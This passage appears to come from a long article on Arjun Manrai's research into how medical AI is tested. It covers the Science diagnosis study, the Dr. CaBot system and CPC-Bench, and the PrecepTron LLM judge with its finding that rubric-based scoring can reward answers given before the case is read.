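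Some commentators had interests of their own. Ewen Harrison, who called the study important but wanted trials before any change in practice, edits NEJM AI alongside the senior authors. Aldo Faisal, who criticised the use of a closed American model, leads a project to build an open European one.

Manrai and Rodman have both said bluntly that the results don't justify replacing doctors. In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Rodman said he did not want "AI doctor companies" to use the results as a reason to cut physicians out or supervise the software less. By June he had told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the most obvious use for the technology was to prevent errors by detecting when a doctor may be heading in the wrong direction.

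### A study that seemed to find the opposite

Two weeks before the *Science* paper, another Harvard-affiliated team published what looked like a contradiction. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including o1 and GPT-5, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models usually reached the right final diagnosis. On questions about the early differential diagnosis, however, their failure rates often exceeded 80%. (The hospital group's press release, Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, went further and had every model failing more than 80% of the time.)

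Most of the conflict comes from how the questions were marked. Each question asked for all the options that applied, and a model passed only if it chose every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it will get at least one condition wrong, and so fail, on about 80% of such questions. The models' overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and by that measure they did only about 8 points worse on differential diagnosis than on choosing tests.

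A list with the true diagnosis and four wrong ones would get a perfect Bond score in the *Science* study, but would fail under Rao and colleagues' rules, which allow no wrong choices. Both rules are defensible. A doctor who wants a reminder of what she might have missed can ignore a few bad suggestions, but if software ordered tests by itself, every wrong item on its list could lead to a needless scan.

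Rao and colleagues also left the reasoning setting off in models that had one, to test the base models. Models optimised for reasoning still did better than the rest. The *Science* study tested a reasoning model working as designed, so its results are closer to what a user would get.

No doctors took the test either. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot compare models with clinicians, yet they conclude that models settle on an answer too early while clinicians keep other possibilities open. They may be right, but without physicians' scores under the same all-or-nothing marking, nobody knows whether an 80% failure rate is bad. In the emergency data, o1 missed a third of the diagnoses at triage and the physicians missed about half, which suggests that early diagnosis is hard for both.

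### Dr. CaBot

A CPC discussant has to name a disease and argue for that diagnosis in front of colleagues. Scoring only the final answer doesn't test the argument. Manrai and Buckley built a system called Dr. CaBot, named after Richard Cabot, to attempt both the diagnosis and the argument.

CaBot runs on OpenAI's o3 and adds two searchable collections. The first holds more than 6,000 past CPCs. CaBot converts the new case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the two past cases with the closest numbers, and gives o3 the expert's discussion from each as a model of style. The second is an index of about 1.6 million abstracts from leading clinical journals, which o3 can search up to 25 times as it builds its argument and chooses its citations. CaBot then writes a discussion in prose. It can also produce slides and a narrated talk of about five minutes, in which the developers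 told it to include "um" and "uh".

On 8 October 2025 NEJM published one of CaBot's discussions, about a 36-year-old man with sepsis, beside that of Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician well known for his diagnostic skill. Caruso reports in *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case* that this was the first AI-generated diagnosis the journal had published, and that CaBot and Dhaliwal reached comparable final diagnoses by different routes. According to NEJM Clinician, neither had access to the other's reasoning, and the editors left any errors in CaBot's text for readers to find.

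Buckley and colleagues also ran a blinded test. Five internists read CaBot's discussions of 27 recent cases next to the ones NEJM had published, and tried to tell which was which. They misjudged the source in 46 of 62 trials (74%). They also rated CaBot's discussions more highly, including for their citations and how well they engaged the reader.

If the internists had been guessing, they would have been wrong about half the time. Being wrong three-quarters of the time suggests that they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, perhaps because they expected the better-written discussion to be the human one. The 62 trials came from only 31 side-by-side pairs, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The developers had refined CaBot specifically to sound like a CPC discussant, and the test shows that they succeeded. This has a drawback in medicine, because a wrong diagnosis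 is harder to catch when the argument for it is polished.

A harder trial tested CaBot on 72 patients referred to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose doctors have been unable to diagnose their illness. CaBot used GPT-5.4 instead of o3 and worked from a summary letter for each patient. It identified the correct broad category of disease in 50 cases (69%) and the specific diagnosis or gene in 46 (64%).

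Those figures should be read with caution because, for 46 of the patients, the "correct" answer was only the network's best guess from the medical records. CaBot named the specific diagnosis in 72% of those 46 cases, but in only half of the 26 that the network had actually evaluated and solved. That result is still remarkable, since these patients had remained undiagnosed after extensive evaluation.

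Along with CaBot, the team introduced CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks drawn from 7,102 CPCs and 1,021 of NEJM's picture quizzes. On the standard task, o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases and in its top ten in 84%. In an earlier study, twenty internists, who could search online, scored 24% and 45%, though on a somewhat different set of cases.

o3 did worse on the other tasks. When it saw only the first event in a patient's story, its top ten diagnoses included the right one in 27% of cases. When it had to recall the source for a clinical claim from memory, it named the right paper 32% of the time. Letting the smaller o4-mini search a database raised its score on that task from 25% to 47%, which helps explain why CaBot has one. When o3 had only the images and tables, without the written history, it ranked the right diagnosis first in 19% of cases.

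## What tests of medical AI measure: his methods and public views (2023 to 2026)

Comparing a model with a doctor requires deciding what counts as a good answer. Manrai has argued publicly about how to decide that, and in September 2026 his lab released a tool that automates part of the work. Early experiments with the tool cast doubt on scoring guides his own group had relied on.

He was a founding deputy editor of NEJM AI under Kohane, which gave him some influence over the evidence the field publishes. Before the journal existed, he was interviewing researchers on *NEJM AI Grand Rounds*, a podcast NEJM Group launched in December 2022. He co-hosted it with Andrew Beam, a machine-learning researcher at Harvard's school of public health, with whom he had written a 2020 JAMA article on why machine-learning results in health care are hard to reproduce. In the podcast's trailer, Manrai said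 he was excited about a future for medical AI that "rests on strong clinical evidence".

Most of the guests build or study medical AI, but in November 2024 the hosts interviewed Courtney Hofmann, whose son had seen 17 doctors over three years. According to NEJM Group's episode notes, her use of ChatGPT led to the diagnosis, tethered cord syndrome, and a neurosurgeon who also appeared on the episode confirmed it. A single case doesn't show how often chatbots mislead parents. Measuring that requires a test and an agreed way to score it.

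### Whose values a model reflects

Some medical questions have no single answer that can be marked correct. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024), a New England Journal of Medicine article that Manrai co-wrote, gives the example of a 14-year-old boy who is at the 10th percentile for height, with no known cause for being short. His growth hormone level peaks at 8 in a stimulation test. The usual threshold for a normal result is 10 in the US and 7 in many other countries, so he would be classed as deficient in the US but normal in those countries. Two years of daily injections might make him 2 cm taller, or do nothing.

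The researchers gave GPT-4 this case three times, asking it to answer as the boy's doctor, as his insurance company and as his parents. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), reporting on a talk by Kohane, describes a similar case. GPT-4 recommended treatment when it answered as a paediatric endocrinologist, but produced a scientifically grounded argument for refusing to pay when it answered as an insurer.

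Yu and colleagues look for help in medical decision analysis, a method from the 1950s that separates the probability of an outcome from its utility, meaning how much somebody values it. One way to measure utility is the standard gamble. A patient chooses between living in poor health for certain and a gamble that gives normal health with probability $p$ and death with probability $1-p$. The researcher varies $p$ until the patient has no preference. If normal health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, then

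$$u(\text{poor health})=p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p$$

A patient who would accept at most a 10% risk of death to be cured of an illness gives life with that illness a utility of 0.9.

A model could predict the boy's growth perfectly and still give him bad advice, because the advice reflected how much someone else values 2 cm. It may be hard to identify whose values a model reflects. OpenAI had only about 40 contractors write and rank answers to fine-tune InstructGPT, an earlier model. Yu and colleagues want models to reflect patients' values openly, but they do not resolve what should happen when the boy, his parents and the insurer disagree.

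The same difficulty affects how researchers score medical AI. Experts wrote the marking schemes for the management cases in the *Science* study, and some marks presumably depend on agreeing with those experts about which risks are worth taking.

In 2024 Manrai also warned in the New England Journal of Medicine that AI-written text could degrade medical records. Doctors rely on those records to treat patients, and developers train later models on them, so an unchecked error can harm both patient care and future models.

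### Physicians as the standard

In 2025 Manrai, Rodman and two co-authors published *When It Comes to Benchmarks, Humans Are the Only Way* in NEJM AI. There is a good case for that view, because a model's score can look poor until one sees how doctors did on the same cases, as with the emergency patients at triage.

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, a paper from Manrai's lab, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) ask whether the physicians used as a baseline for AI should be average doctors or experts, and generalists or specialists. They also ask how reliable the doctors who grade the answers are. Most studies use a small panel, often from one hospital, and they warn that these problems could become a "reproducibility crisis". Manrai had raised the subject in *Nature* in July 2026, in *Medical AI has a measurement problem*.

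Two studies that *Nature* published about six weeks before his article show how much a test's results can depend on what it measures. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* describes both. MIRA, a German system, works through a simulated medical record and can choose from more than 85,000 actions, such as ordering a test or admitting the patient. Across more than 500 emergency cases, it was right about 87% of the time, compared with 78% for a panel of six doctors. It also ordered roughly twice as many tests. An accuracy score includes the diagnoses those tests found but not their cost or false positives.

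The other system, Google's AMIE, matched 21 British GPs on clinical reasoning in 100 simulated cases that ran over several visits. Its treatment plans followed official guidelines more closely than theirs. Doctors may depart from guidelines when a patient's circumstances call for it, so scoring plans on adherence favours AMIE.

MIRA's co-developer Jakob Kather seems to accept the general point. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) call for tests of reasoning, safety and resource use, because testing final answers alone is not enough.

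### Pictures, text and new information

Manrai has also worked on two studies of weaknesses that an ordinary accuracy score can hide. The first, *Multimodal foundation models exploit text to make medical image predictions*, appeared in Nature Communications in 2026. Multimodal models accept pictures as well as text. If they exploit the text, a benchmark that pairs a scan with a description of the patient may overstate how well a model reads scans, because the model may have relied mainly on the description. The CPC-Bench results are consistent with this, since o3 did far worse when it had only a case's images and tables.

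The other study, led by Liam McCoy and published in NEJM AI in 2025, used script concordance testing, an exam format that medical schools have had for decades. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new finding. The person or model judges how much the finding changes the likelihood that the diagnosis or treatment is right. According to the abstract of *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, the researchers assembled 750 questions from ten international datasets, nine of them previously unreleased.

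Examiners normally score these tests against the answers of a panel of experts instead of a conventional answer key. Each answer earns credit according to how many of the experts chose it. If six of ten experts think a finding makes a diagnosis slightly more likely and three think it changes nothing, the first answer earns full marks and the second earns half.

Models often scored below senior residents, which AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes to overconfidence. Overconfidence lowers scores heavily in this format because a model that moves to the end of the scale loses marks wherever the experts moved only a little. In ICT&health's *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, McCoy adds that models overrated trivial details, and that some methods for making them more helpful had made the overconfidence worse. The models date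 from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The test measures the ability to change a probability by the right amount when a result comes in, which Manrai also tested in Boston doctors in 2014.

### PrecepTron

Grading by doctors is slow and expensive, so many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers from people or other models. The judge uses a rubric, the same written scoring guide that a doctor would use. Buckley and colleagues tested how well LLM judges work and then trained their own, called PrecepTron.

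The researchers began by collecting 9,217 scores from earlier studies and some unpublished work in a dataset called GRAND-ROUNDS. Eleven physicians had given these scores to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The dataset covers most of the tasks in the *Science* study, including those involving emergency patients.

They then fine-tuned a separate version of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), as the judge for each rubric. They trained on 2 to 46 cases per task and kept the rest for testing.

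With so few examples, a model that could change all its parameters might just memorise the scores. The researchers therefore used low-rank adaptation, which leaves each large table of parameters $W$ as it is and learns a small correction to it:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall, narrow table with $r$ columns and $A$ is a short, wide one with $r$ rows. PrecepTron uses $r=16$ and $\alpha=32$. If $W$ had 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, ordinary fine-tuning would adjust 25 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 160,000.

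Physicians had given most answers high marks, so a judge that gave every answer high marks would have looked accurate. To prevent this, the researchers repeated the rarer low and middling examples during training. Without this repetition, accuracy on the teaching cases hardly changed, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the physicians' scores on the test cases, and how often physicians agreed with each other.

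| Task | Physicians | PrecepTron | Qwen3-32B before training | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPCs | 92% | 92% | 82% | 87% | 74% | 83% |
| Emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 86% |
| Teaching cases | 77% | 81% | 76% | 75% | 82% | 78% |
| Landmark cases | 67% | 61% | 46% | 30% | 28% | 68% |
| Management cases | 95% | 80% | 72% | 71% | 84% | 80% |

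PrecepTron matched or beat the physicians' agreement with each other on three of the five tasks. That is a good result for a model small enough to run on one graphics processor inside a hospital, so that patient records never have to leave the building. But the abstract's claim of physician-level scoring "across tasks" is too broad. On the management cases, PrecepTron fell 15 points short of the physicians' agreement, and all three of the larger commercial models did better than it by Cohen's kappa.

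The definition of agreement is also generous. Two scores on the Bond scale agree if they are within one point of each other, so PrecepTron and a physician count as agreeing even when one gives an answer a passing 4 and the other gives it a failing 3.

The disagreement among commercial models is a stronger argument for the project than PrecepTron's own scores. When the models marked the same landmark answers with the same rubric, Gemini gave an average of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%. None was consistently strict, and Claude was the harshest on the CPCs but the most lenient on the emergency patients. A reader who compares scores from two studies with different judges could easily mistake a difference between judges for progress in AI. Within a single study, a harsh judge may mark people and models down equally, which would leave the gap between them intact.

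Buckley and colleagues next used PrecepTron to re-mark the answers from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on. The new scores reproduced the studies' main findings, including GPT-4's high accuracy on CPCs. For the emergency patients, accuracy again rose from triage to admission, and o1 performed "on par" with the physicians at each stage. The *Science* paper had reported a significant lead for o1 at the first two stages, so the new scores support the general pattern more strongly than the model's superiority.

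### Diagnoses from the first forty words

Because marking took little work, the researchers could run an experiment that would have given a panel of doctors too many answers to mark. They gave GPT-5 only the first 10 tokens of a case (a token is a word or part of one), asked for an answer, and repeated this with longer and longer extracts. The 50 CPCs they used had all appeared since the start of 2025, after the model's training data ended.

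A typical case presentation is about 1,080 words long. Given only the first 50 tokens or fewer (roughly 40 words), GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in its top ten for 21 of the 50 cases (42%). It had the diagnosis in its top three for seven cases (14%) and ranked it first for six (12%).

One extract read, in full, "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". GPT-5 first suggested anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks the brain, and it was right. This would be a very poor guess at an ordinary hospital, but the disease is presumably far more common among the 19-year-old women whose cases a medical journal publishes. Buckley and colleagues suggest that models match a few details to a typical patient. GPT-5 may also have learned which diseases make good teaching cases. If so, it was applying Bayes' rule sensibly, but using how common the disease is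 in published cases rather than among ordinary patients.

The other two tasks fared worse. GPT-5 earned at least 80% of the available marks on all four landmark cases from 50 tokens or fewer. In three of those cases, none of its three suggested diagnoses was correct. For a patient with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, it suggested depression, a hidden cancer such as colorectal cancer, and heart failure. The rubric gives credit for setting out possibilities with evidence for and against them, and a model can evidently earn most of that credit without identifying the correct diagnosis.

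On the management cases, GPT-5 reached 80% on four of five questions when given 50 tokens or fewer of the case, and on three of those when given only ten. One extract stopped partway through the word "cirrhosis", but the question that followed asked whether to drain fluid from the patient's abdomen and chest. This revealed much of what a doctor would need to know, and a competent general answer was enough.

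PrecepTron may account for some of this. In one CPC, a 70-year-old woman had a hole between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of an earlier heart procedure. GPT-5 suggested three explanations for a racing heart, none of which mentioned the hole, and PrecepTron gave the list full marks. Buckley and colleagues call this borderline, but it looks like a clear mistake. For the landmark cases, PrecepTron had learned from 93 answers to just two cases, and the researchers did not report having physicians re-mark the answers to the short extracts. They advise others to check a judge again on every new task.

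Even so, the experiment weakens parts of the *Science* study. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd had objected that the study's rubrics favour long, comprehensive answers, and singled out o1-preview's wide lead on the management cases. The experiment, from Manrai's own lab, supports that objection. If a model can score 80% before it has read the case, a large lead over doctors may mostly come from listing everything that could be relevant, since a busy doctor loses marks for writing only what she would do next.

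Other results from the *Science* study are more convincing. o1-preview ranked the right diagnosis first in 52% of CPCs, far more than the 12% GPT-5 got from the opening words, so most of o1-preview's successes probably required reading the case. In the emergency department, o1 improved as the records filled up, which suggests that it used the new information.

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that checks the wrong things. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted single medical errors in otherwise unchanged answers and had models re-mark them on three other medical benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same, in one example even when a dose was wrong by a factor of 100. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors and thought about 80% would change a diagnosis or a patient's care. Rubrics worked best when they included a specific fact to check, but their writers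 can't anticipate every mistake.

### Human standards and an automated judge

Manrai declared humans "the only way" a year before PrecepTron. The two are consistent if he meant that models should be compared with physicians, since doctors still have to answer the questions and PrecepTron marks their answers alongside those of the model being tested. Its training and testing also depend on doctors' scores. If he meant that humans should do the marking, PrecepTron is a partial retreat, made for the practical reason that no panel would mark thousands of answers to half-finished cases. Buckley and colleagues still want physicians to evaluate how AI affects decisions and patients in practice.

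They also admit that PrecepTron inherits the preferences and biases of the panel that trained it. When it reproduces a study, it shows that someone else can apply the original graders' standards consistently. It can't show that those standards were right. If the graders were too impressed by fluent writing, PrecepTron will be too, and it will repeat the error thousands of times. (The researchers did retrain it for the landmark cases without any AI-written answers, and found no sign that it was rewarding an AI style of writing.)

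Manrai encountered a version of this problem in genetics, where a variant looked harmful because of who was in the comparison group. Here the comparison group is 11 physicians. An automated judge lets researchers replace that panel, for example by training a second version on scores from specialists or from doctors in another country, and then check whether the models still score higher. Buckley and colleagues propose this use, but their paper does not include such a comparison.
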